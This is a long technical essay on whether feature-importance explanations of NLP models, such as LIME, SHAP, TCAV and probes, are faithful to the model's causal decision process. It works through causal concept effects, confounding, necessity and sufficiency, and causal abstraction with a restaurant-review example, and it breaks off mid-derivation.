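# Whether feature-importance explanations are faithful to a model's causal decision process

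## Importance scores, faithfulness and the causal terms needed

A feature-importance explanation gives each feature of a machine-learning model's input a number, as a measure of how much that feature matters to the model's prediction. In models that process text, the features are usually words, but they can also be concepts, meaning properties of a text that people can name, such as the quality of the service in a restaurant review. Interest in these importance scores grew with neural networks. A person can follow a decision tree rule by rule, but a network computes its prediction from a great many numerical weights, none of which has an obvious meaning. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) surveys more than 110 methods of explaining language-processing models. One reason it gives for wanting an explanation is that it may expose a shortcut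 in the training data, or a reliance on gender or race, before anyone uses the model. An explanation can only do this if it is faithful, meaning accurate about what produces the prediction.

### One review and its scores

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses a one-line review as a toy example: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The explained model, the one whose predictions need explaining, is a classifier that takes the text and returns a probability for each rating from one to five stars. Weighting the stars by these probabilities gives a single predicted rating, say 3.6.

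An explanation over words often divides up the gap between this output and a reference output. For sentiment the reference can be the model's output for an empty string, an example that *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives. If the empty string gets 3.0, the words have 0.6 to share among them, perhaps like this (the numbers are invented):

| | excellent | lobster | and | decor | but | rude | waiter |
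|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | +1.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

A concept-based explanation starts from a label for each concept. In the toy example, food and ambiance are positive, service is negative, and noise is not mentioned. Each concept score measures the effect of changing one label. Changing service from negative to positive might score +1.1, changing food from positive to negative −1.6, changing ambiance from positive to negative −0.7, and adding a complaint about noise −0.4. Ranked by absolute value, the concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise.

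Neither list can be derived from the other. "Excellent" praises both the lobster and the decor, so part of its score belongs to food and part to ambiance, but the word scores don't show how much belongs to each. No word in the review refers to noise, but noise can still have a concept score because the diner might have complained about it.

Abraham and colleagues also give star ratings for edited versions of the review. The original has four stars, the version with a friendly waiter has five, and the version with terrible lobster has two. These ratings represent human readers' judgments, so checking the classifier's explanation against them would be a mistake. A badly trained classifier might ignore the food altogether, and a faithful explanation of it would give food a score of zero.

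All of these scores are local, since they explain one prediction. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all the texts it may receive. The local and global rankings can differ without either being wrong. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a feature may matter globally but not in a given case, or the reverse. For example, mentions of noise might barely affect the average rating but determine the rating of a review that complains only about noise.

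### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and most researchers cite this definition. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

Lyu and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from plausibility with two extreme cases. A copy of every weight in the network would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but no reader could understand it. If one instead asked people which words in a review they would rely on to rate it, and presented their answer as an explanation of the classifier, everyone would find it convincing even though it had no connection with the classifier.

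An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation shows how the model actually reached it. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues on attention weights, which a network computes to combine information from different words and which people often read as importance scores. Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while its predictions still depended on gender. Someone who trusted the attention weights would have concluded that the model was unbiased.

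An implausible explanation is harder to interpret, because either the model works in a way no person would or the explanation is wrong about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues found such a case in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The training data suggest that the explanation was still right about the classifier, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

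Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people easily mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system, because the explanations look more sensible when the prediction is correct, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its output.

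### No agreed formal definition

Jacovi and Goldberg, like Lyu and colleagues, state that the field has no consistent formal definition of a model's "reasoning process". In practice, researchers define faithfulness through whatever test they run. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to a few assumptions, one of which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption, using the counterexample of sorting algorithms, which can return the same sorted list by entirely different steps. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must deviate from it somewhere. They ask for a graded measure that would show when a method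 is faithful enough to use.

Definitions of faithfulness still differ in work from 2026. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns explanations that a language model writes about its own answers, requires the explanation to mention inserted text if and only if the insertion changes the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank had already argued in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) that tests which edit the input and compare outputs measure only whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other. They consider this consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because the network might produce the answer and the explanation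 through separate processes.

Whether an explanation counts as faithful can depend on the test used. For example, an explanation of a model's rating for the review "Excellent lobster, superb wine" might pick out only the word "excellent". A sufficiency test keeps only that word and measures how much of the model's score for its predicted rating remains. A comprehensiveness test deletes the word and measures how far the score falls. If either adjective alone is enough for five stars, "excellent" does very well on sufficiency and very badly on comprehensiveness.

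Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two tests, and a third that compares the scores with changes in output under small perturbations, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and conclude that the disagreement is mostly not measurement error. Everyone requires an explanation to be accurate, but a list of scores alone does not specify what it should be accurate about. The +1.0 on "excellent" might predict how the output changes when someone deletes the word, or it might only show where the word ranks in importance.

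To judge faithfulness, we can read an importance score as a claim about what the model would have predicted if the text had been different. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) uses this causal reading and proposes a minimum condition, order-faithfulness, which requires a method to rank changes in the order of their causal effects.

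### The main families of methods

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, deletes random subsets of words from the text and obtains the explained model's prediction for each altered version. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores.

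**Shapley-value methods** use a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to predictions under the name SHAP. A word's score is the change in output when that word is added, averaged over every order in which the words could be added. Suppose a model returns 3.0 for no words, 4.4 for "excellent", 2.0 for "rude" and 3.2 for both. "Excellent" raises the output by 1.4 if added first and 1.2 if added second, so its score is +1.3. "Rude" lowers it by 1.0 if added first and 1.2 if added second, so its score is −1.1. The scores sum to 0.2, the difference between the output for no words (3.0) and the output for both (3.2). Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain a prediction as a simple sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions they consider desirable,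 including that the contributions add up to the prediction.

**Gradient methods** use the slope of the model's output with respect to the numbers that represent each word inside the network. A steep slope means a tiny change in those numbers would change the output a lot. Integrated gradients, a common variant, accumulates the slopes along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input, so the score doesn't depend on the slope at a single point. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, discuss these methods alongside Shapley and perturbation methods, and stress that each method's scores depend on choices such as the reference input and path. They cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings).

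Inside the network, a text becomes a long list of numbers called its representation. A **probe** is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from the representation, such as whether a review praises the food. If the probe can do this, the network has encoded that information.

A **concept activation vector** is a direction in a model's representation space that stands for a concept. To find it, researchers fit a linear boundary between the representations of texts that have the concept and those of texts that lack it, then take the direction perpendicular to the boundary. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), in the version Abraham and colleagues use, computes how quickly each of the model's outputs changes as the representation moves in that direction.

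A successful probe can mislead because a network may encode a concept without using it. The restaurant classifier's representation might contain enough information to tell seafood restaurants from pizzerias even if the predicted rating doesn't depend on the difference. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built an artificial task whose labels had nothing to do with grammatical tense or number, and found that language models encoded both features anyway. Lyu and colleagues conclude that findings about what a model encodes are correlational, and that a claim about what it uses needs causal evidence. Unlike a probe, TCAV involves the model's output, but this doesn't establish whether the direction it finds represents the food or everything that tends to accompany good food in reviews.

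### The restaurant graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly cause which. Gat and colleagues draw one for the restaurant reviews, which come from a collection in which people rewrote each review one concept at a time. In words, its arrows are:

- circumstances of the visit (unrecorded) → food, service, ambiance, noise
- food, service, ambiance, noise → text of the review
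- food, service, ambiance, noise → the diner's own star rating
- style, syntax and length (unrecorded) → text
- text → the model's prediction

Another arrow connects the text and the diner's rating. It may point either way, because some diners choose the stars and then write to match, while others write first. The diner's rating is distinct from the prediction, which is the output of the explained model and is based only on the text.

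Unlike the full data-generating process, the graph doesn't include the exact mathematical relation behind each arrow. It records an analyst's beliefs about causes, and those beliefs may be wrong.

An **intervention** sets the service from outside, written do(service = good), as if someone sent a friendly waiter to every table and left the kitchens alone. Observing good service means selecting the reviews in which the service happened to be good. Those reviews get high predictions partly because of the food, since well-run restaurants tend to have both good waiters and good cooks. The intervention doesn't change how often the food is good, so any change it causes in the average prediction is due to service. The causal concept effect is the difference between the average predictions under do(service = good) and do(service = bad).

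**Counterfactual text.** An intervention can also apply to a single review. The counterfactual text is what the same diner would have written about the same evening if the waiter had been friendly, for instance "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." Gat and colleagues compare it with someone else's review, "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service," which has the same four concept labels but a different dish and writing style. Producing a true counterfactual would require the complete data-generating process, which nobody has for restaurant reviews, so every usable counterfactual is an approximation.

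Service affects the prediction only through the text, so the text is a **mediator** on the path service → text → prediction. Holding a mediator fixed blocks the effect that runs through it, so if the text stays the same, a change in service cannot change the prediction. Concepts can also be mediators. No concept causes another in the restaurant graph, but in a medical example from Gat and colleagues, a patient's cough may cause a sore throat, and a written account of the symptoms mentions both. The cough's total effect on a model's prediction includes any effect through the sore throat. An analyst who wants only the direct effect holds the sore throat fixed.

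**Confounder.** Another path links service and prediction but carries no effect of service: service ← circumstances → food → text → prediction. The circumstances of the visit are a common cause of service and prediction, and food lies on the path from circumstances to prediction. Circumstances and food are both confounders because they make service and prediction correlate beyond the effect of service. Holding food fixed closes this path.

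A **collider** is a variable that two arrows on a path point into, such as the diner's rating in service → rating ← food. Such a path carries no association until someone holds the collider fixed, for example by looking only at three-star reviews. If the service in one of those reviews was excellent, something else was probably poor, quite possibly the food. This selection alone can make good service and bad food go together in the sample.

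**Adjustment and the back-door criterion.** To adjust for a set of variables is to compare only cases in which they have the same values. The back-door criterion, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a rule for choosing the set. It must contain nothing that the concept causes, directly or indirectly, and it must block every path between concept and prediction that begins with an arrow into the concept. For service, every such path begins with service ← circumstances. The circumstances are unrecorded, so nobody can hold them fixed, but each of these paths goes on through food, ambiance or noise, and fixing all three blocks them all. The average prediction under an intervention is then

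E[prediction | do(service = s)] = Σ P(food, ambiance, noise) × E[prediction | service = s, food, ambiance, noise],

where the sum runs over all combinations of the other three labels. In practice, one compares reviews with good and bad service inside each combination, and weights each comparison by how common the combination is.

The adjustment set must exclude the diner's rating because service affects it. If diners write the review before choosing a rating, the rating is a collider between service and text. Holding it fixed would then distort the comparison, because among reviews with the same stars and other labels, those with good service would tend to have less enthusiastic wording. If diners choose the rating first, it is a mediator, and holding it fixed would remove part of the effect. Style has no connection with service in the graph, so ignoring it does not bias the average, although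 Gat and colleagues note that matching on style makes an estimate from a small sample more precise.

All of this depends on the graph having no missing arrows or variables. Another toy review in Gat and colleagues begins "Too expensive", but price is not one of the four concepts. If expensive restaurants have better waiters and also draw more complaints about the bill, price is a common cause of the service and the text, and comparing reviews with equal food, ambiance and noise does not control for it.

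## Why a faithful explanation should match the effect of a change

### Average and individual effects

The causal concept effect comes from research on image classifiers. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, describe a network that recognises bicycles and whose training photographs often show bicycles and cars together. If editing the cars out leaves the output for "bicycle" virtually unchanged, the network doesn't rely on cars, however closely its predictions correlate with them. CaCE measures the average result of such edits. For a text classifier f and a concept C that changes from c to c′, it is

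CaCE(C, c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where E is the average over the texts X that the data-generating process would produce under each intervention. Statisticians know the same quantity as the average treatment effect. Both terms use the same classifier and, apart from the intervention, the same data-generating process. Neither refers to a particular diner or evening, so style and the unaffected concepts vary as they normally would.

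For a single review, Abraham and colleagues define the individual causal concept effect:

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x).

Here x is the actual review and u stands for the circumstances of the visit, which the formula holds fixed. The first term is still an average because a diner could describe the same evening in several ways. Suppose the lobster reviewer could have described a friendly waiter in three equally likely ways, for which the classifier predicts 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 stars. The average is 4.7, the actual review gets 3.6, and the effect of better service is +1.1. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) also fixes the circumstances of the writing, so the counterfactual is a single text and no average is needed.

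An average can hide large individual effects. If loud music raises the predicted rating of half the reviews by 0.5 and lowers the rest by 0.5, its CaCE is zero even though it changes every prediction. Abraham and colleagues also define an absolute causal concept effect, which ignores the sign of the CaCE, but it takes the absolute value only after averaging over texts, so opposite effects still cancel. They built their benchmark around ICaCE because they think the most practical question is why a model gave its output for an actual input.

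The average also depends on which reviews it includes. Suppose better service adds 0.5 stars when the food is good and 1.5 when it is bad. If 60% of all reviews report good food, the CaCE is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.9. But if only 30% of the reviews that complain about service report good food, averaging over the complaints alone gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.2. Gat and colleagues' estimator covers the whole collection by approximating whichever version of a review is missing. A review that doesn't mention the service needs two approximations, one with good service and one with bad.

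### Total and direct effects

Goyal and colleagues' equations generate all the concepts together, then overwrite one and leave the others unchanged. Goyal and colleagues note that changing one concept alone may be impossible, for example when two concepts exclude each other. It is also unrealistic when one concept causes another. Suppose slow waiters let the food go cold, which adds an arrow from service to food in the restaurant graph. Sending better waiters then improves some of the meals too, and the reviews mention both improvements.

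This makes food a mediator, so the total effect of service now differs from its direct effect, which is measured with food held fixed. Suppose the classifier adds 1.1 stars when the description of the service changes from negative to positive, and 1.6 stars when the description of the food does. If better service also changes the food from negative to positive in a quarter of cases, the total effect of service is 1.1 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 1.5 stars, and the direct effect is 1.1 stars.

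This difference matters for faithfulness because the arrow from service to food describes restaurants, not the classifier. If a classifier ignored every word about service but responded to the food, service would have a direct effect of zero and a total effect of 0.4. An owner who wants to know whether training the waiters would raise the predicted ratings needs the total effect, while an auditor checking whether the classifier responds to service needs the direct effect. Gat and colleagues' definition of CaCE gives the total effect unless the analyst also holds the mediators fixed. If the mediators are not held fixed, a score of 0.4 for service would match the CaCE but wrongly suggest to the auditor that the classifier responds to service.

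### What a concept's effect assumes about writing

Anyone with access to a classifier can measure the effect of replacing one word with another, such as "rude" with "friendly". They run the classifier on both versions of the text and subtract one output from the other. The result depends only on the classifier and the two versions.

A concept can't be overwritten directly because it has no fixed place in the text. Goyal and colleagues draw the same contrast between pixels and concepts, and they write their expectation with a subscript g, which stands for the process that turns concepts into images. The same classifier can have one causal concept effect (CaCE) when g pastes the same picture of a car into every photograph and a different one when g is the way cars really come to appear in street scenes.

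The same goes for reviews. A friendly waiter might lead the diner to change one adjective, or to write the whole review more warmly. If the classifier gives the first version 4.7 stars and the second 4.9, the effect of service is 1.1 or 1.3, depending on how diners write. We can't tell which is right by running the classifier. Wu and colleagues point out that a neural network is deterministic and can be fully inspected, but nobody ever observes the counterfactual text. Every statement about a concept's effect therefore combines a checkable fact about the model with an assumption about how people write.

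### The argument

Gat and colleagues argue that causality belongs in the definition of faithfulness, because a model may encode many features that it doesn't use. Their reasoning relies on three premises:

1. A faithful explanation describes what produces the prediction.
2. What produces the prediction is whatever would change it if someone altered it.
3. A correlational score can be identical for two models that respond differently to the same change.

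It follows that a correlational score cannot guarantee faithfulness.

Premise 3 is the easiest to establish, since one example is enough. Suppose half the reviews in a collection praise the food, half praise the service, and the two verdicts agree 80% of the time. A "food classifier" returns 1 for good food and 0 for bad. A "service classifier" returns 0.6 for good service and 0 for bad. The simplest correlational score for service, which Goyal and colleagues call CONEXP, is the average output for reviews with good service minus the average for reviews with bad service. This score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the food classifier and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 for the service classifier. But changing the service alone has no effect on the food classifier's output and an effect of 0.6 on the service classifier's.

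Adjustment would expose the difference here because the collection includes reviews that praise the food and criticise the waiter. If the verdicts on food and service agreed in every review, and the service classifier returned 1 instead of 0.6, both classifiers would give the same output for every review, and no calculation on those reviews could tell them apart. Someone would have to write a new review with good food and bad service and run both classifiers on it.

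Goyal and colleagues found nearly the same thing in trained networks. They trained small networks to tell images of a single horizontal bar from images of a single vertical one, and varied how often each kind of bar was red rather than green. They then measured the true effect of colour by recolouring the test images. When 98% of horizontal and 2% of vertical training bars were red, recolouring changed the average output by 0.47. With 99% and 50%, the change was 0.39. TCAV, the method based on concept activation vectors, scored colour at 0.96 in both cases. It scored colour at 1.0 both for a network trained with 99% and 1%, where the true effect was 0.58, and for one trained with 90% and 10%, which had learned to ignore colour completely.

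TCAV made this error even though it uses a network's internal representations as well as its output. But it correctly scored colour at zero when colour and orientation were unrelated in the training images. A score without causal grounding may be right, but a reader can't tell from the score alone. Gat and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which a hidden confounder reverses the order of two effects while the correlational scores stay the same.

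### Prediction as a rival criterion

One could reject premise 1 and ask only that an explanation be useful for prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does so, on the ground that people mainly want explanations in order to understand how a model behaves around a given input. Its measure compares how often an observer correctly predicts the model's output on related inputs with and without the explanation:

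normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An observer whose accuracy rises from 70% to 79% has made up 9 of the 30 missing percentage points, a gain of 0.3. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanation misled the observer. One advantage of this criterion is that nobody needs to define the model's "reasoning process" first.

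But an explanation can improve predictions even if it names something that only correlates with the real cause. Suppose an explanation of the food classifier says that it responds to service. An observer without any explanation guesses correctly half the time. One who believes this explanation is right on 80% of the reviews in the collection, because food and service agree that often. The gain is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which is high given that the classifier doesn't use service at all. If two reviews differed only in the service, the same observer would expect the output to change, but it never would.

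The measure also depends on what the observer already believes. Someone who already assumes that ratings depend on the food gains nothing from a correct explanation, even though the explanation is just as accurate. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* averages over five predictor models, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but the gain still depends on the predictors as well as on the explanation and the explained model.

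Much of the disagreement disappears once one specifies the related inputs. If they are counterfactual texts that differ in one concept, an observer who knows the original output and predicts the new one has also predicted the individual effect, which is the difference between the two outputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that giving a model an input is itself an intervention. On this view, even LIME's test of fidelity, which compares the outputs of the simple model and the explained model on neighbouring inputs, compares causal facts. The two criteria differ when the related inputs come from ordinary data, because concepts keep their usual correlations there and a wrong explanation can still meet the predictive criterion. Premise 1 seems the better account of what "faithful" means.

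The rival view has a good objection to the usual causal tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that most earlier evaluations vary one concept at a time and therefore miss interactions between concepts. For its own related inputs, it uses real records that differ from the original in up to two features. Tests that change only one feature at a time can fail badly, even for a very simple classifier.

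### Two cues, either of which is enough

Premise 2 comes from a well-established view of explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt interventionism, the view that explaining an event means finding what makes a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the idea to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis. In Lewis's version, an event depends on a cause if it would occur with the cause and not without it.

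Mueller also gives the standard counterexample, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken without any one of the throws, so by the simple test neither throw caused it to break.

Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a text contains cue A or cue B, and 0 otherwise. A might be praise for the food and B praise for the service. The classifier ignores a third cue, C. If a text contains all three, deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1, so each deletion has zero effect. A ranking that matched these effects exactly would rank A and B, which the classifier uses, the same as C, which it ignores.

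The ranking can also be wrong. Suppose the output is 0.8 if A or B is present, plus 0.1 if a minor cue D is present. Deleting D from a text with all the cues lowers the output by 0.1, while deleting only A or only B doesn't change it. D therefore ranks first, although A and B together contribute eight times as much.

Averaging over many texts helps, but how much it helps depends on the texts. In the first classifier, A changes the output only when B is absent, so the CaCE of A equals the share of texts without B. This is 0.5 if half the texts lack B and 0.05 if one in twenty does. The CaCE of C is zero for any collection of texts.

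In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022), Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues argue that the word "important" is ambiguous. It may mean that the prediction will change if the feature changes (necessity), or that the prediction will stay the same as long as the feature remains (sufficiency). Their example is the sentence "I hate women". For a perfect hate speech detector, "women" should be fairly necessary, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should not be sufficient, since merely mentioning women is not hateful.

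They define both as probabilities over texts x′ in the neighbourhood of the original text. For a cue and a prediction y,

necessity = P(removing the cue changes the prediction | x′ has the cue and the prediction y),

sufficiency = P(adding the cue produces y | x′ lacks the cue and has another prediction).

The table shows the results of applying these definitions to the "A or B" classifier and to one that requires both A and B. The neighbourhood is all eight combinations of A, B and C, each equally likely. The first and last rows are for the text that contains all three cues.

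| | Cue A in "A or B" | Cue A in "A and B" | Unused cue C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when the cue is deleted | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Necessity | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Deleting one cue does not separate A from C in the "or" classifier. The Shapley value does, but it is the same for "or" and "and", so it does not show whether the prediction would survive the loss of one cue. Necessity and sufficiency each distinguish all three columns, but A is more necessary under "and" and more sufficient under "or". The results also depend on which neighbouring texts are used. If nearly all of them contain B, the necessity of A in the "or" classifier falls towards zero while its sufficiency stays at 1.

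Balkır and colleagues show that reporting both necessity and sufficiency is useful in practice. They measured the two for words that name social groups, in sentences given to hate-speech classifiers. High sufficiency and low necessity corresponded to different kinds of false alarm. If a group's name is sufficient for a classifier to predict hate speech, the classifier can be expected to flag harmless sentences, such as one saying that the speaker lives with two members of the group. If the name is not necessary for that prediction, the classifier can be expected to flag abuse of things that are not protected groups, such as cauliflower.

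Like CaCE, these quantities require interventions. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) discusses a purely probabilistic version, which measures sufficiency by P(prediction | cue) and necessity by P(cue | prediction). For the unused cue C in the "or" classifier, sufficiency is 0.75, the share of all texts that get a 1, and necessity is 0.5, the share of all texts that contain C. Treating these values as importance scores would give C substantial importance, although it has no effect on the prediction.

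In the "or" classifier, deleting A and B together changes the output from 1 to 0, while deleting A and C, or B and C, changes nothing. Testing sets of cues therefore finds the pair that matters, which is why *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* scores subsets of features. To pick out single cues, *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) freezes one feature and measures how much this reduces the number of altered inputs that flip the prediction. If A is frozen, no change to the other cues can flip the prediction, but if C is frozen, deleting A and B still does.

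A logical approach gives the same result. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes earlier work that looks for minimal sets of features that make all the others irrelevant to the prediction. The text with all three cues has two such sets, one with only A and one with only B. Darwiche and Hirth call each set a sufficient reason and combine them into a "complete reason", which here is "A or B", the classifier's actual rule.

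The number of subsets to test grows quickly with the length of the text, and a review of 20 words has over a million. Mueller, who writes about components inside a network rather than words, suggests a greedy search as a compromise. He recommends adding causes as well as removing them. Inserting A into a text that has neither A nor B changes the output from 0 to 1, while inserting C leaves it at 0.

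It is uncertain how often overdetermination occurs in language models. Mueller cites evidence that networks contain a great deal of redundancy, but he says that when several components produce the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so removing one has a measurable effect. As of 2024, he knew of no demonstration that large language models contain groups of components that are simultaneously and fully redundant. He still thinks it is wrong to dismiss the missed causes as a small loss, because some kinds of phenomena may be more redundant than others, which would make the errors systematic.

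None of this justifies going back to correlation. Mueller considers several other theories of causation and keeps the counterfactual one, partly because researchers can intervene on a network at will. But premise 2 should be read to cover more than single deletions. The causes of a prediction include anything that would change it in combination with other changes, and a list of the effects of changing one thing at a time in a single text can omit such causes.

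### Equal effects from different mechanisms

Another objection is that effects matter but don't reveal the decision process. Like Lyu and colleagues' sorting algorithms, two networks can return the same outputs by different steps, and every concept then has the same effect on both. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that LIME gives identical explanations for models that behave the same but have different internal structures, and that its developers present this as an advantage. In causal terms, such methods treat the model as two variables, an input that causes an output, with nothing in between.

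A post by the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The network might add the first two and then the third, or add the last two and then the first. In either case, raising any of the numbers by one raises the output by one, so measuring input effects cannot show which procedure the network follows.

An effect of zero is also ambiguous. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. A concept could likewise trigger much computation in a network without changing the output. Mueller examined a small language model that continues numbered lists. An earlier analysis, which kept only components that affected the output, had found a component for "next in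 the sequence" but not what fed into it. When he measured effects on that component instead of on the output, he found earlier components that detected particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

How serious this objection is depends on what the explanation is meant to describe. A ranking of concepts does not itself describe intermediate steps. If "food matters more than service" means that changing the food would change the prediction more than changing the service would, two networks with identical behaviour should get the same ranking. But matching the effects of changes is not enough if the ranking is supposed to describe a reasoning process, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness.

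**Causal abstraction** extends the test to the inside of the network. One starts with a hypothesis in the form of a simple algorithm with named variables, and matches each variable to some part of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on a part of the network always has the same result as the matching intervention on the algorithm. In Geiger, Harding and Icard's notation,

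τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the interventions.

The Stanford AI Lab post tests the adding network by swapping values between two runs, which is called an interchange intervention. The inputs 1, 3 and 5 give 9, and the inputs 4, 5 and 6 give 15. If the network adds the first two numbers first, some part of it holds 4 in the first run and 9 in the second, and copying the 9 into the first run should produce 9 + 5 = 14. If that part held the sum of the last two numbers instead, the copied value would be 11 and the output 1 + 11 = 12. The swap can therefore distinguish the two procedures, even though they give the same output for every input.

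Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The post cites experiments in which networks performed a task perfectly but scored below 100% on this measure. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat such measures as degrees of faithfulness, the graded notion Jacovi and Goldberg asked for. Their reply to the objection keeps the connection between producing an output and altering it, and applies it to internal states as well as to the text.

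The reply has a weakness in the matching step. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the answers. Researchers could not find the algorithm's variables in any groups of neurons. They found them only after rotating the space of neuron activations so that each new coordinate mixed several neurons. Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which translations one allows, and Geiger, Harding and Icard build this dependence into their definition.

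The test is uninformative if the translation is unrestricted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment, they tried to match language models with random, untrained weights to an algorithm for indirect object identification, the task of working out which of two named people receives something. With a flexible enough translation, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%, although the models could not do the task.

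Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, such as rotations. Causal abstraction does not require that restriction, which amounts to assuming that networks store information linearly. This may be roughly true of language models. In 2025 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, but they cited small recurrent networks that do. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues consider a general restriction to linear translations too strict, and would treat each proposed decomposition of a network as a hypothesis to test.

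Evidence about mechanisms thus depends on an assumption about encoding, much as the effect of a concept depends on an assumption about how people write. However, Sutter and colleagues found that as training went on, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the translation may be evidence of whether a network has learned the algorithm.

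## How confounding makes a score rank the evidence wrongly

### The simplest correlational score

CONEXP, the score that came out the same for the food classifier and the service classifier, is short for "conditional expectation". For a model f and a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0),

CONEXP(C) = E[f(X) | C = 1] − E[f(X) | C = 0].

CaCE has the same form, but with do(C = 1) and do(C = 0) in place of the observed values. Goyal and colleagues used CONEXP as a non-causal baseline, and *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) calls the same calculation the naive method. CONEXP needs only the model's outputs and the labels of one concept. Its formula doesn't refer to any particular text, so every review in a collection gets the same score for a given change.

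To see what CONEXP measures, suppose the output is a weighted sum of binary concepts, none of which causes another. The weight wᵢ of concept Cᵢ is then its causal effect, and

CONEXP(Cᵢ) = wᵢ + Σ wⱼ × [P(Cⱼ = 1 | Cᵢ = 1) − P(Cⱼ = 1 | Cᵢ = 0)],

where the sum runs over all the other concepts. Each term in the sum is another concept's effect, multiplied by how much more often that concept occurs with Cᵢ than without it. A concept adds nothing if it is equally common in both groups or if the model ignores it.

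The same split works for models that are not weighted sums. Let z stand for the values of the confounders and m(c, z) for the average output when C = c and the confounders equal z. Then

CONEXP(C) = Σ P(z) × [m(1, z) − m(0, z)] + Σ [P(z | C = 1) − P(z)] × m(1, z) − Σ [P(z | C = 0) − P(z)] × m(0, z).

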